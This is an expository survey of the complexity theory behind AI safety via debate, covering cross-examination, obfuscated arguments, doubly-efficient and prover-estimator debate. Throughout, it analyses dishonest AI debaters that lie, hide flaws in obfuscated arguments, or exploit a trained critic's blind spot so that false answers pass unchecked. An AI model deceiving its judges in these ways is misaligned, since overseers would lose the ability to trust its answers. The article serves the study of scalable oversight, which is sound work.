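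The other direction is harder, because a false colouring might fail on a single line out of 2⁵⁰, which random questions would almost never find. Babai and colleagues make the flaw visible almost everywhere with the algebra behind the sum-check protocol. The table holds the values of a polynomial that agrees with the prover's solution on bits but also has values at other numbers. The judge proceeds in two stages:

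1. It looks up entries at random to test whether the table is close to some polynomial of low degree.
2. It runs a sum-check with an ordinary, adaptive prover on a sum of squares that is zero only if the solution has no flaw. The judge looks up the last value in the table instead of computing it.

A liar can corrupt a few entries and still pass the first stage, but if 1% of the entries differ from the polynomial, the liar's chance of passing the second stage rises by at most one percentage point.

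Theorists have proved that NEXP is larger than NP, so a judge who questions separated provers can verify claims that have no short written proof. Whether NEXP is larger than PSPACE remains unproved, though most theorists expect it. Even finding an oracle with which separated provers go beyond PSPACE would be a breakthrough, because Fortnow and colleagues showed that it would prove that some NP problems can't be solved by computers whose memory is limited to a power of the logarithm of the input's length.

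Honest provers also have to agree on which solution they are defending. Exchanging red and blue turns one valid colouring into another, so two provers who each found a colouring separately might contradict each other. They could agree to use the first valid colouring in alphabetical order, but finding it may be harder than the original problem. Babai and colleagues show that the honest provers need only exponential time for questions that a computer can answer in exponential time without guessing.

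This theorem, like IP = PSPACE, doesn't relativise, because the algebra again needs values that a black box doesn't give.

### Cross-examination

A skilled critic can find a single bad line without algebra. Babai and colleagues mention older work by Janos Simon and Pekka Orponen on games between a table of fixed answers and an optimal opponent. These games also decide exactly the problems in NEXP. In the colouring problem, the opponent names a line whose ends have the same colour in the table. The judge looks up the two colours and checks that a line joins the points. If a black box stores which points are joined, this check takes one query.

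For this to work in AI debate, the rules have to make a debater answer as if from a fixed table. *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) proposes cross-examination for this purpose. In 2019 the team had people debate physics puzzles, hoping that judges would pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. The team developed cross-examination because dishonest debaters often escaped refutation by using phrases with two meanings and choosing between them later.

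In their example with primes, a debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are four. It counts three primes up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". If "between" includes 5, the second count is right (5 and 7), but the debater has counted 5 twice. If it excludes 5, the ranges don't overlap, but the second count is wrong. The debater can defend whichever step the opponent attacks by choosing the meaning that makes that step correct.

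In cross-examination, the opponent can question a copy of the debater as it was just after writing the claim. The copy has no information about which step the opponent will attack or what other copies have answered. In the example, the copy defines the range as the numbers above 5 and up to 10, and the opponent then attacks the count. The opponent may ask a question several times, perhaps ten, and choose which answer to show the judge.

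Applied to the colouring problem, with an oracle that tells whether a line joins two points, the debate runs as follows:

1. The arguer claims that a valid colouring exists.
2. The critic names two points that it alleges have a line between them and the same colour.
3. The judge checks the line with one query to the oracle.
4. The critic asks one copy of the arguer for the first point's colour and another copy for the second's. If the colours match, the critic wins.

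If the claim is true, every copy of an honest arguer can answer from the same valid colouring, and the critic finds no clash. If the claim is false, any colouring the copies answer from contains a clash that the critic can name. A single copy that heard about both points would always name two different colours, as the first prover did.

The critic can still catch a liar whose copies answer at random. If we give each point the colour that its copies name most often, at least one pair of joined points must share a colour. The copies name that colour with probability at least 1/3 for each point, so if the critic asks about each of the two points ten times, it has at least a 96% chance of hearing the shared colour at least once for each. Repeated questions don't hurt an honest arguer, because its copies always agree.

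Barnes and colleagues describe the same effect in a debate about a computation whose snapshots are too big for the judge to read. The arguer can only describe a midpoint vaguely, and after two rounds, exponentially many snapshots may fit each description, so the critic can't tell which half to dispute. If copies of the arguer from the start of the debate answer questions such as "what is bit 40 of snapshot 1,000?", the arguer is committed to every snapshot at once. The critic can then trace the error to a single step, which involves few enough bits for the judge to check.

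*Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, a catalogue published in July 2020, therefore lists debate with cross-examination separately from ordinary debate. It describes its results as lower bounds, and cross-examination does reach beyond NEXP if some NEXP problems have complements outside NEXP. The same rules also cover the complements of NEXP problems, because the debaters can swap roles when the disputed claim is that no colouring exists. Brown-Cohen and colleagues later use cross-examination in debates with much smaller computations, where one debater computes and the other points to an alleged error.

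### Binding the claim and freeing the critic

The colouring problem shows the effect of rules that bind each side in turn. The last column is for a set of points joined by 2⁵⁰ lines, where the best possible colouring has one clash.

| Arguer | Critic | Chance of exposing the lie, four points | Chance of exposing the lie, 2⁵⁰ lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names colours after hearing the line | Picks any line | 0 | 0 |
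| Settles a colouring first | Knows the colouring and picks a line | 1 | 1 |
| Settles a colouring first | Picks a line at random | At least 1/6 | About 1 in 10¹⁵ against the best colouring |
| Settles a colouring after reading the critic's choice | Writes down its line in advance | 0 | 0 |

The judge can verify more when the claimant's answer to each question is fixed in advance, because that answer shouldn't depend on what else the critic asks. Fixing the critic's questions in advance reduces what the judge can verify, since the critic has to choose them in response to the claimant's answers to find the flaw.

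The yes debater lost the copying game because it had to commit to a single string. It could have won by committing to a table with an entry for every x, so the game is not a counterexample. Fixing the claimant's answer to each question in advance does not put it at a disadvantage, as long as its answer can still depend on the question.

The two demands can apply to the same debater. Under the rules of Barnes and colleagues, both debaters make arguments and raise objections. Cross-examination holds copies of a debater to the claims it made, while the debater itself still listens to its opponent and chooses what to attack.

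A debater whose copies answer separately resembles a player with imperfect recall, which in game theory means one who forgets what it has seen or done. Feigenbaum, Koller and Shor (1995), in *A Game-Theoretic Classification of Interactive Complexity Classes*, studied debates in which one or both players have imperfect information or imperfect recall, and obtained new descriptions of NEXP and coNEXP. The exact rules matter a great deal, and Feigenbaum observes that no family of games with imperfect information fits a complexity class as robustly as open games of polynomial length fit PSPACE.

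### A consistent liar whom nobody questions well

Suppose an arguer has settled on a false colouring of 2⁵⁰ points with a single clash, and every copy of the arguer answers faithfully from it. A critic who knew nothing about the colouring would have almost no chance of finding the clash, so the arguer's commitment would not help the judge. Barnes and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the two debaters are copies of each other, so each knows what the other would answer.

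Knowing every answer isn't enough either if the critic can't find the flaw. Barnes and colleagues consider a debate over whether any string x has a certain property. The honest debater has a sound general argument that such a string exists, but neither debater knows which string it is. The dishonest debater says there is none and repeatedly divides the possible strings in half. The honest debater can only guess which half contains x, so it almost always loses. Cross-examination exposes no inconsistency, because the dishonest debater has given the same answer throughout.

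Many errors can go undetected in the same way. If the debaters can count primes exactly only over short ranges and have to estimate the rest, an arguer who overstates the count below 2²⁰ by 1,000 can spread the surplus evenly. Each time the critic has to choose a half at random, it discards about half of the remaining errors. After ten choices, about one error is left, with ten splits still to go.

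Something similar happened in one of the physics debates, where a single person wrote both sides. The dishonest side used Bernoulli's principle to argue that water would squirt farther from one pipe than from another. The writer was fairly sure this was wrong, because it would have allowed a perpetual motion machine if there were no friction, but she couldn't find the faulty step. The perpetual-motion argument might have persuaded a judge on its own, but Barnes and colleagues wanted judges to settle debates by checking one small claim rather than weighing two large arguments.

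Human debaters can't be copied, which raises a further difficulty. Barnes and colleagues suggest rewinding the debate whenever an answer surprises the opponent, then replaying it with that answer settled. This relies on good faith and could take exponentially long. They also suggest teams of two, where a debater's partner answers the same question without having seen the later discussion. The opponent's partner then sees both answers and tries to identify the one written without that knowledge. A reader objected that a team with less than an even chance of winning could make a challenge and guess, since a correct guess wins the debate.

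Training may not converge with AI debaters. A dishonest debater's copies need to agree with one another while remaining unpredictable to an opponent who is also a copy. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two identical players, where partners who make different moves lose and teams have no secret way to coordinate. If partners always choose rock, the other team can choose paper, and if they choose independently at random, they match only a third of the time. Barnes and colleagues think the cross-examination game has no equilibrium, in which case there is no stable optimal strategy for training to reach.

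The NEXP result assumes optimal play. Under the catalogue's definition, a proposal reaches a class if a human judge has some polynomial-time strategy under which every optimal model answers every question in that class correctly. The judge might still be unable to tell whether a particular model is optimal. In the comments on the catalogue, one person argued that nobody can build a machine that solves problems outside P, so arguments about optimal play don't establish that any real system is safe. Another replied that trained models won't be literally optimal, but that knowing what an optimal one would do is still useful.

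## 2018 to 2024: AI debate with unbounded and with efficient debaters

The claim that AI debate reaches PSPACE depends on optimal play. In 2018, Irving and colleagues stated as a theorem that every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play, over polynomially many turns, gives the right answer. A debater plays optimally if, whenever it can force a win, it chooses a message that preserves that ability. The verdict is right as long as the debater on the correct side plays optimally, whatever the other debater does. But developers don't know in advance which side is correct, so both debaters have to be capable of optimal play.

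Irving and colleagues call their complexity results analogies and don't expect trainable models to solve all of PSPACE. In practice, debate depends on how debaters behave when they play almost optimally. Irving and colleagues hope that such debaters would sometimes miss arguments but wouldn't set out to mislead, though they describe this hope as "far from a solid argument". In their one small experiment, two agents competed to convince an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit, and the debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

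The debaters also need to be evenly matched, because an arguer much stronger than the critic may be able to tell lies that the critic can't refute. Irving and colleagues suggest using the same network for both roles and letting each debater read the other's activations, the numbers that a network computes on the way to its output. With that access, deliberate lies would be trivial to discover, though perhaps still hard to refute.

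### Flaws that neither debater can find

An honest debater can know that an argument is wrong without knowing where. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) calls this the obfuscated arguments problem. One of its examples is RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two primes that nobody has publicly factored. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime. A dishonest debater who says it is prime can pick some number X and claim that there is no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but an honest debater who could always tell which one could use this ability to factor the number. The dishonest debater can likewise insist that the honest debater's proof contains a mistake somewhere. The judge then sees two long arguments, and almost every step it might check is correct in both.

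Barnes and Christiano think a judge could learn to distrust this particular argument about factors. They found it harder to rule out the arguments people constructed in physics debates, and as far as they could tell, such arguments were possible for every physics question they had studied. They concluded that if the debaters have only polynomial time, a judge can essentially trust only conclusions in MA, where a randomised test checks a written proof.

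### An honest debater on a budget

Doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2023 and published at a conference in 2024, starts from a narrower task. A program M answers a question in T steps, and at some of these steps it queries an oracle that stands for human judgement. The program can be a list of instructions in ordinary language. For example, a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine helps students learn might instruct it to find the relevant studies, discard any with a clear methodological flaw, keep only randomised trials that ran for at least six weeks, and combine the results statistically. The oracle decides whether a flaw is clear. People could check the whole run, but they might have to make up to T judgements.

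The definition describes a protocol by three quantities: the running time of the honest debaters, the running time of the judge, and the number of queries that the judge makes to the oracle. The protocol must also be complete and sound against opponents with unlimited time. The protocol is doubly efficient if three conditions hold:

- The honest debaters need only polynomial time.
- The judge's time grows at most linearly with the length of the question and the length of an oracle query.
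- The number of queries grows more slowly than the length of the question, and ideally doesn't grow at all.

In the 2024 version, Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare their protocols with the 2018 model, where the honest debater has unlimited time and the number of human judgements can grow as a power of T. In their protocols for deterministic judgements, the honest debater needs time proportional to T log T and the number of human judgements is constant. They assume that the debaters predict the oracle's answers accurately, but the debaters may lie about those answers.

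### Halving a computation of a million steps

The first protocol is the snapshot debate from the proof that debate equals PSPACE. The critic repeatedly chooses one half of the run to dispute until one step remains. The judge checks this step with at most one query to the oracle and checks that every snapshot has a valid form. If M uses S bits of memory, the judge needs time proportional to S log T.

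Suppose M reads a legal code of 2²⁰ clauses, one per step, and queries the oracle on whether each is ambiguous. It keeps a flag that starts at 0 and switches permanently to 1 at the first ambiguous clause. M outputs 1 if the flag is still 0 at the end. Only clause 700,000 is ambiguous, but the arguer claims that the flag ends at 0.

A critic that responds to the arguer always wins. It needs to run M only once, before the debate, although in the proof by Brown-Cohen and colleagues it reruns M on the disputed stretch in every round. The critic compares each of the arguer's snapshots with its own record. If they differ, it picks the first half of the stretch, and otherwise it picks the second. The disputed stretch therefore always begins with a correct snapshot and ends with a false one. After twenty rounds, the stretch is a single step that M would not take. The judge has read twenty midpoint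 snapshots and made at most one query, whereas M made about a million.

An honest arguer can also compute everything before the debate by running M once and keeping the record. During the debate, it looks up whichever snapshot the critic's choice calls for. So both debaters can finish computing beforehand, and only the critic's choice of halves has to wait.

To see why, suppose that the critic publishes its twenty choices, which lead to clause 700,000:

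1. The arguer truthfully says that the flag is 0 after 524,288 clauses. The critic's list picks the second half.
2. The arguer truthfully says that the flag is 1 after 786,432 clauses. The critic's list picks the stretch before this point, because it contains clause 700,000.
3. Both ends of this stretch are now correct, so the arguer answers honestly from here on and wins.

The false step is somewhere after clause 786,432, where the flag would have to change back from 1 to 0, and the debate never returns there. The critic loses even though it knew which clause was ambiguous. If the rules had let it name a clause for the judge to ask about, it could have won by writing down "700,000" in advance, just as a critic could reveal the planted yes. Under the halving rules, it has to find a false step in the arguer's account of the run, and the arguer decides where that step is.

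As in the prime-counting debate, a critic that makes secret random choices can guarantee only a 2⁻²⁰ chance of exposing a false claim. The lie is hardest to catch when the arguer gives every midpoint correctly and lies only about the outcome, so that only the last step is false. The critic would need about 727,000 debates to have an even chance of catching this lie. Over those debates, the judge would check more than two-thirds as many steps as the whole run contains.

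### One transcript and one challenge

Halving saves little if M uses a lot of memory, because each snapshot may be almost as long as the run. Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoid snapshots by adding cross-examination and letting the judge read only selected parts of the debate. The protocol then needs only one challenge:

1. The arguer writes out a transcript of M's run, with one bit for each step.
2. The critic names a step that it says is wrong, and the bits that this step depends on.
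3. The judge reads those bits and checks the step, with at most one query to the oracle.

The judge's time is proportional to l log T, where l is the length of an oracle query and T is the number of steps M runs. With 1,000-bit queries and 2²⁰ steps, l log T is about 20,000, since the judge may need to look up 1,000 bits, each with a 20-bit address. The judge's time does not depend on how much memory M uses.

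An honest arguer can write the transcript without hearing anything from the critic, so it can be a precommitted debater. The critic must read the transcript before it names a step. If it published its choice in advance, it would lose to an arguer that got that step right and made an error elsewhere. A critic that has already run M can point to the first bit where the arguer's transcript differs from its own. That bit must be wrong, because every bit it depends on comes earlier and is correct.

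Allowing only one challenge also limits what a dishonest critic can do. Irving and colleagues considered a debate over a proof thousands of pages long, in which the critic has to name the first mistake. If the step it names is valid, the critic can't move on to another, because it has already committed to that step as the first mistake.

### When the oracle answers at random

People often disagree about whether a clause is ambiguous or a flaw is clear. A more realistic oracle answers yes with some probability, such as the chance that a randomly chosen person would say yes. The deterministic protocols fail with such an oracle because, as Irving and colleagues had noticed, an arguer can choose outcomes that each look plausible but are extremely improbable together. For example, if 100 steps each have even odds, the arguer can write down yes for all of them. The critic can't object to any single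 yes, although the whole sequence has a probability of only 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Irving and colleagues left this problem open.

The protocol for random answers takes the choice of outcomes away from the arguer. Each step of M's run becomes a round:

1. The arguer states the probability p that the next bit is 1, given the earlier bits that it depends on.
2. Each debater asks a separate copy of the other for a random number between 0 and 1. The two numbers are added, and only the fractional part is kept.
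3. If the result is at most p, the next bit is 1. Otherwise, it is 0.
4. The critic may stop the debate and challenge p. The judge then samples the oracle's answer many times, and rejects the arguer's claim if the observed frequency is too far from p. If it is close enough, the judge accepts the claim.

If the critic never stops the debate, the last bit is the verdict. In the caffeine example, the arguer might say that 3/4 of people would find a clear flaw in a certain study. If the critic disputes this, the judge asks human raters, and the arguer wins if the proportion who find one is close enough to 3/4.

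Suppose that p is 0.75 and the two numbers are 0.62 and 0.71. They add up to 1.33, and dropping the whole number leaves 0.33, which is below p, so the next bit is 1. If the debater that chose 0.62 had seen the other number first, it could have chosen 0.2 instead, giving 0.91 and changing the bit to 0. One honest debater is enough to keep the draw fair, as with the random strings that debaters combined for a judge in the sealed game, but only if the other debater can't see its number before choosing. This part of the protocol therefore requires the debaters to be oblivious rather than adaptive.

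The other parts still need some adaptation. The critic has to see p before deciding whether to challenge it. The honest arguer can't write a full transcript in advance, because each p may depend on bits the debaters haven't drawn yet. But it responds only to those bits, not to the critic's arguments, so it could commit in advance to a program that computes each p from the earlier bits.

### Small errors in many judgements

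Even an honest arguer will get p slightly wrong, and small errors can add up over a long computation. The theorem therefore covers only programs M that are K-Lipschitz for some number K, meaning that if no oracle probability changes by more than ε, the probability that M outputs 1 changes by less than about Kε.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the condition with two ways to summarise a survey. Suppose 1,000 people answer a yes-or-no question, and each recorded answer has a 0.1% chance of being wrong. If M picks one person at random and reports the recorded answer, these errors change its probability of reporting yes by at most 0.1 percentage points. If M reports whether the number of yeses is odd, it will be wrong about 43% of the time. They argue that a result this fragile would mean little even if the judge could ask everyone. Chen and colleagues rely on a related kind of stability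 in their single-prover protocols.

Suppose M outputs 1 with probability above 2/3 when the correct answer is yes, and below 1/3 when it is no. By the theorem, the judge then accepts with probability at least 3/5 when the answer is yes and at most 2/5 when it is no, however the dishonest debater plays. A single verdict may be wrong up to 2/5 of the time, but the majority verdict of about 135 debates is wrong less than 1% of the time.

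The number of human judgements grows with K² and doesn't depend on the length of the run, but with the constants in the published protocol, a single challenge requires about 20 million samples even when K = 1. The proof also requires the honest arguer to estimate each probability to within 1/1,200. The protocol is therefore far from practical, though another proof might need fewer samples. Every program of T steps is K-Lipschitz for some K proportional to T, but the judge saves work only if K grows more slowly than the square root of T.

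*Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization* contains a version of this proof checked in the proof assistant Lean. It covers the protocol's correctness and the number of oracle queries, but not other computation. It uses different constants and takes random numbers from an outside source rather than from the debaters, so the protocol doesn't need to stop the debaters from seeing each other's numbers.

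### Solutions that the arguer has to find

So far, M has worked out the answer itself. For many questions, it is much easier to check a proposed solution, which complexity theorists call a witness, than to find one. In the caffeine example, the researcher might ask the arguer to come up with a plan as well as carry it out. The plan and its justification are then the witness, and M checks each part of the justification before following the plan.

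The arguer begins by writing down the witness. The debaters then argue about M's check of the witness, using the written transcript if the oracle is deterministic and the random draws if it isn't. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the deterministic version works for every problem in NP with access to the oracle. The random version works for problems in MA with access to the oracle if M is K-Lipschitz, and has the same bounds of 3/5 and 2/5.

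The honest arguer needs only polynomial time once it has a witness, but the theorems don't count the time to find one. The critic doesn't need its own witness, since it only has to find the mistake in M's supposed check of the arguer's witness. It does have to read that witness, which the arguer can write before the critic says anything.

| Protocol | What the honest arguer can prepare | What the honest critic must see | Honest debaters' time | Judge's time | Judge's queries |
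|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halving | A record of one run, from which it looks up each snapshot | Each snapshot, before it chooses a half | T log T | S log T | Constant |
| Written transcript | The whole transcript | The transcript, before it names a step | T log T | l log T | Constant |
| Random answers | A program for computing each p | Each p, but not the other side's random number | K²T log T | K² + l log T | K² |
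| With a witness | The witness, and what the protocol above allows | The witness, and what the protocol above requires | As above, once the arguer has the witness | As above | As above |

The times and numbers of queries in the table leave out constant factors.

### Less work for the judge, but no larger class

These results imply that the earlier limit on efficient honest debaters still holds with an oracle, so the second debater saves the judge work but doesn't let it decide more problems. A polynomial-time judge with enough access to the oracle could run M alone, after getting a witness from a single prover if M needs one. This agrees with the limit that Barnes and Christiano described.

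The halving protocol still covers all of PSPACE if M may run for exponential time, but the honest debaters may then need exponential time too. If the honest debaters have to be efficient, debate no longer covers all of PSPACE, even though the critic can respond as freely as before.

This can still save people a lot of time. A person who takes a minute to judge each clause would need almost nine years of full-time work to judge a legal code of 2²⁰ clauses. With a critic that can correctly predict how people would answer, the person needs to make only one judgement.

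This calculation assumes that people can judge every step of the run. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers an AI that has learned shortcuts that people can't judge directly. The AI could replace each shortcut with a series of steps that people can judge, but the full version might be too long to write. For example, if a run has 1,000 shortcuts and each replaces 1,000 steps, the full version would have a million steps. An apparent solution is for the arguer to expand only the shortcut that the critic challenges, which would require about 2,000 steps in total.

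This plan fails against obfuscated arguments. Suppose the arguer divides the possible factors of a huge number into 1,000 ranges and claims that none of them contains a prime factor. If the number is the product of two large primes, at most two claims are false, but neither debater knows which. The critic would have to check every range to be sure of challenging a false claim, so the plan would no longer save work.

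The same post suggests letting the critic set a test. The critic multiplies two primes it has chosen and asks a fresh copy of the arguer about the factors of the product. The critic knows the answer, so it can expose a copy that only pretends to know. This works only if the copy can't tell the test from a real question and the critic can create questions along with their answers. The post gives a puzzle based on a cryptographic hash function for which the critic can't create such questions. A reader pointed out that the copy could say it didn't know, and one reply conceded that nobody yet knew how to make this protocol work. Protocols from 2025 and 2026 take other approaches to obfuscated arguments.

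### Training against a frozen critic

In the deterministic protocols, the honest critic can follow one fixed program that runs M, compares the result with what the arguer says, and challenges accordingly. Soundness holds against every arguer this critic might face, so developers could freeze a critic that carries out the program correctly, and even show it to the arguer. However long the arguer trained against this critic, it would never learn to win with a false claim. With random answers, it could win with a false claim at most 2/5 of the time.

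Freezing such a critic would also prevent the unstable training that worried Irving and colleagues, because the critic couldn't forget how to expose lies. They suggest that training against a pool of opponents from earlier stages can sometimes help. The first version of the Go program AlphaGo used such a pool, but later versions didn't need one.

But a trained critic may only approximate the program. Suppose a frozen critic correctly predicts people's judgements except for clauses with a double negative, which it always expects people to find clear. If such a clause is ambiguous, the arguer can call it clear and the critic won't object. In an ordinary legal code, the critic might miss only one ambiguous clause in a thousand, but an arguer that drafts the code can put every ambiguity in a double negative. Training rewards the arguer for finding this error, and the frozen critic never learns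 to correct it. Repeating the debate doesn't help, because the critic makes the same mistake each time.

The judge doesn't catch the lie either, because it checks only the step that the critic challenges. This doesn't contradict the soundness theorem, which covers every possible arguer against an honest critic but not a critic with a blind spot. The lower limit of 2⁻²⁰ for random choices doesn't apply, since the critic doesn't choose at random.

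A critic still in training could correct its mistake if it occasionally challenged a clause with a double negative. The judge would ask a person about the clause, the critic would win whenever the clause was ambiguous, and training would then reinforce the challenge. But if the critic never tried such a challenge, it couldn't discover its mistake.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a game-theoretic reason to train both debaters by self-play. In each debate, the side with the correct answer has an efficient strategy that wins more often than not against every opponent. This shows that a good strategy exists, but not that training will find it. The 2024 version describes the honest debater as the expected outcome "if training succeeds". The researchers propose continuing the debates after training without human judges, and trusting the arguer's answer unless the critic objects. Any remaining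 blind spot would then let a false answer through unchecked.

Training the critic more can't correct a mistake that human judges make. If people consistently call a certain kind of ambiguous clause clear, the critic loses whenever it challenges one, so it learns to stop. The slides for Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2024 conference talk list such biases and obfuscated arguments as problems for future work.

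## 2025 to 2026: protocols in which one debater's strategy is settled first

An honest critic loses to an obfuscated argument even when it knows that the argument is wrong, because it can't find the flaw. Two newer protocols let the critic win without finding it. In the first, the critic estimates how likely each part of the argument is to be true, and the arguer has to settle its strategy before anyone can work out a good one for the critic. In the second, the critic picks a part at random, with odds that depend on how the parts support the conclusion, and a single strategy for the critic works against every arguer.

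### Leaders, followers and dominant strategies

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) analyses the first protocol as a game between a leader and a follower. The leader commits to a strategy, and the follower sees it and gives the best reply. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader has chosen the strategy that gives it the best result once the follower has replied. In an approximate Stackelberg equilibrium, neither player could gain more than a small amount by choosing differently.

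A dominant strategy does at least as well as any alternative, whatever the opponent does. In the bit-matching game, a critic who sees the arguer's bit has a winning reply, but neither bit is a dominant strategy, because the critic loses with either one if the arguer chooses the other.

### Betting against an estimator

In prover-estimator debate, Bob never chooses which part of the argument to dispute. He states probabilities, and Alice chooses where to bet against them. The July 2026 version works as follows:

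1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives his probability that the answer is yes. The protocol draws yes or no with that probability, and Alice gets a small reward if the result matches her answer.
2. Alice states whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right. She then splits the claim into q parts.
3. Bob gives a probability that each part is true, which may depend on whether the earlier parts are true.
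4. The protocol draws an answer for each part from these probabilities and combines the answers by an agreed rule, such as a majority vote. If Alice called Bob's earlier probability too low, she gains the combined result (1 for true, 0 for false) minus that probability. If she called it too high, she gains the reverse. If she called it about right, she gains nothing.
5. Alice picks one part. The debate returns to step 2, with that part as the claim and Bob's probability for it as the number in dispute.
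6. After d splits, the judge decides the last claim, and this verdict settles the last bet in the same way.

The debate between Alice and Bob is zero-sum. The stakes grow by a constant factor at each level, so the judge's verdict, which comes last, counts most. Before the judge rules, a copy of Alice that has not seen the debate supplies the evidence that the last claim refers to. As in cross-examination, this holds Alice to one consistent body of evidence.

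Suppose Alice uses the obfuscated argument about prime factors for a huge number that is the product of two different primes. Bob knows the number isn't prime, so he gives her claim a probability of 0. Exactly one prime factor lies below the number's square root. Alice divides the numbers below the square root into four ranges and claims that none contains a factor. As far as either debater can tell, the factor is equally likely to be in any of the four.

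Under the earlier rules, Bob had to pick the false range. Here he can say that the first range has a 1 in 4 chance of containing the factor, the second a 1 in 3 chance if the first doesn't, and the third a 1 in 2 chance if the first two don't, and that the fourth certainly contains it if the other three don't. Overall, each range has a 3/4 chance of not containing the factor. Every draw has exactly one false range, which agrees with Bob's probability of 0 for the main claim.

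Alice now has to bet on a range. If she bets that 3/4 is too low, she gains 1/4 when the range doesn't contain the factor, which happens three times in four, and loses 3/4 when it does. Her average gain is zero whichever way she bets. She could profit only by knowing more than Bob about where the factor is.

### Arguments that withstand small errors

A dishonest Bob could use the same trick to deny a true claim. If the number is prime, he can still give the main claim a probability of 0 and each range 3/4. His estimate for the main claim is off by 1, but his estimate for each range is off by only 1/4. With 1,000 ranges, each estimate would be off by 1/1,000, and an honest Alice would gain almost nothing by betting on any of them.

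The protocol therefore rewards an honest Alice only if her argument is stable. A split is ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in Bob's overall probability for each part lead to an error of at most ρε in the probability of the combined result. When all the parts have to be true, as with the ranges, ρ equals the number of parts. The stakes in the debate grow by a factor of ρ at each level.

This corrects the condition in the 2025 version. The earlier definition limited the error in each part's probability given the answers to the earlier parts, and required the combined error to be smaller than the largest of these errors. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) gave the example of an argument where Bob should believe the main claim with 95% probability if he believes each part with 90% probability.

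The difference matters when errors occur together. Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 published papers support it, and 66 of them do. If Bob's probability for each paper is off by 10 percentage points and the errors are independent, they overturn the majority in only about 1 draw in 5,000. But Bob can arrange his probabilities so that 39% of draws are wrong about 17 randomly chosen supporting papers at once, and the rest are wrong about none. Each paper's probability is still off by 10 points, but the majority is now overturned in 39% of draws. The corrected definition covers errors of this kind, so ρ can be greater than 1, and in this example it is 66/17, or about 3.9.

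In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Beth Barnes called the 2025 condition "pretty strong", since it excluded any argument in which errors accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step. The corrected condition allows such arguments, but the reward for honesty shrinks as ρ grows, and a proof that Alice splits into 1,000 necessary steps has ρ = 1,000.

### What honesty earns

Completeness guarantees that an honest Alice receives at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average, however much computing power Bob has. It requires a ρ-stable argument in which she can answer every part correctly. Geoffrey Irving explained in the comments that she must know the answers because otherwise one could rewrite any problem in terms of polynomials, as in a sum-check, and there would always be plenty of independent evidence that nobody could evaluate.

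The 99 papers show how the growing stakes protect her. Take ρ = 4 and a single split, so that the stakes are 1/16 for the first answer, 1/4 for the combined result and 1 for the judge's verdict. The claim is true, but Bob gives it a probability of 0, which costs Alice the first reward. She calls his estimate too low and lists the papers. Bob then has two ways to continue:

- If he gives honest probabilities for the papers, the combined result is true, and Alice gains 1/4 because his first estimate was off by 1.
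- If he keeps the combined result false by having 17 random papers fail in every draw, his probability for each supporting paper is off by 17/66. Alice picks one, the judge confirms that it supports the claim, and she gains about 0.26.

Either way, she gets more than the 1/16 that an honest Bob would have given her. With more splits, Bob can put off the loss, but it grows at each level.

Soundness covers an Alice who may lie. For every strategy she might adopt, there is a Bob who keeps her average payoff below

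(the proportion of her answers that are correct)/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η,

where η can be as small as we like if Bob has enough computing power. This holds whether or not her arguments are stable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues deduce that if the leader and follower both come within ε/ρᵈ⁺¹ of their best play, Alice answers more than 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly. With ε = 1%, that is 95%. For this result, she must have stable arguments and know the answers on nearly all questions.

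The soundness guarantee holds on average over many questions. On a particular question, Alice may lie and still get the better payoff, so the judge can't tell from a single payoff which side was right.

An argument can become stable if each judgement in it rests on a vote over many independent pieces of evidence, but the protocol can't check that the evidence is independent. If the 66 papers all reuse one faulty dataset, they count as one piece of evidence, and the vote adds no protection. Soundness doesn't depend on stability, but this way of producing stability is safe only when someone can establish independence by other means. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open research problems, adds that most computations will have at least one unstable point. For example, a debater may have to interpret a vague question before presenting any evidence, and the wrong interpretation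 would invalidate everything that follows.

### Building Bob from a fixed Alice

Bob's probabilities don't have to be true. They only have to be good enough that Alice can't tell them from the truth, on average over the questions. The proof constructs them by a procedure that starts with a fixed strategy for Alice:

1. Give every combination of answers to the parts the same probability.
2. Look for a test, built from a few calls to Alice's own strategy, that can distinguish answers drawn from Bob's probabilities from the true answers.
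3. If there is such a test, adjust the probabilities to make it less successful, and go back to step 2.
4. If there isn't, stop.

If Alice regularly won bets against Bob, her calls would distinguish his estimates from the truth and so count as a successful test. For example, if she tends to call Bob's estimates too low when they are too low, the next adjustment raises those estimates. Once no test succeeds, she can't win more than a small amount on average.

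Each adjustment adds a small piece to Bob that calls Alice's strategy, and standard results about this method, online gradient descent, limit how many adjustments he needs. The finished Bob is therefore a modest circuit that calls Alice's strategy many times. Brown-Cohen and Irving describe the construction as playing Alice against herself. Alice's strategy has to be settled first because the construction uses it to build Bob. It builds him level by level, because Alice's choices and Bob's earlier estimates determine which claims come up next.

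Nobody can run this procedure in practice, because steps 2 and 3 compare Bob's probabilities with the true answers, which may take exponential time to compute. The proof shows only that a small enough Bob exists, so developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds one. UK AISI thinks an exponential-time procedure is probably unavoidable here, but lists this as an open question.

Bob also needs more computing power than Alice. In the proof, he tracks every combination of answers to the q parts, so the computation he needs grows exponentially with q. For 99 papers, there are 2⁹⁹ combinations, or about 6 × 10²⁹. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that q stays constant as the questions get longer.

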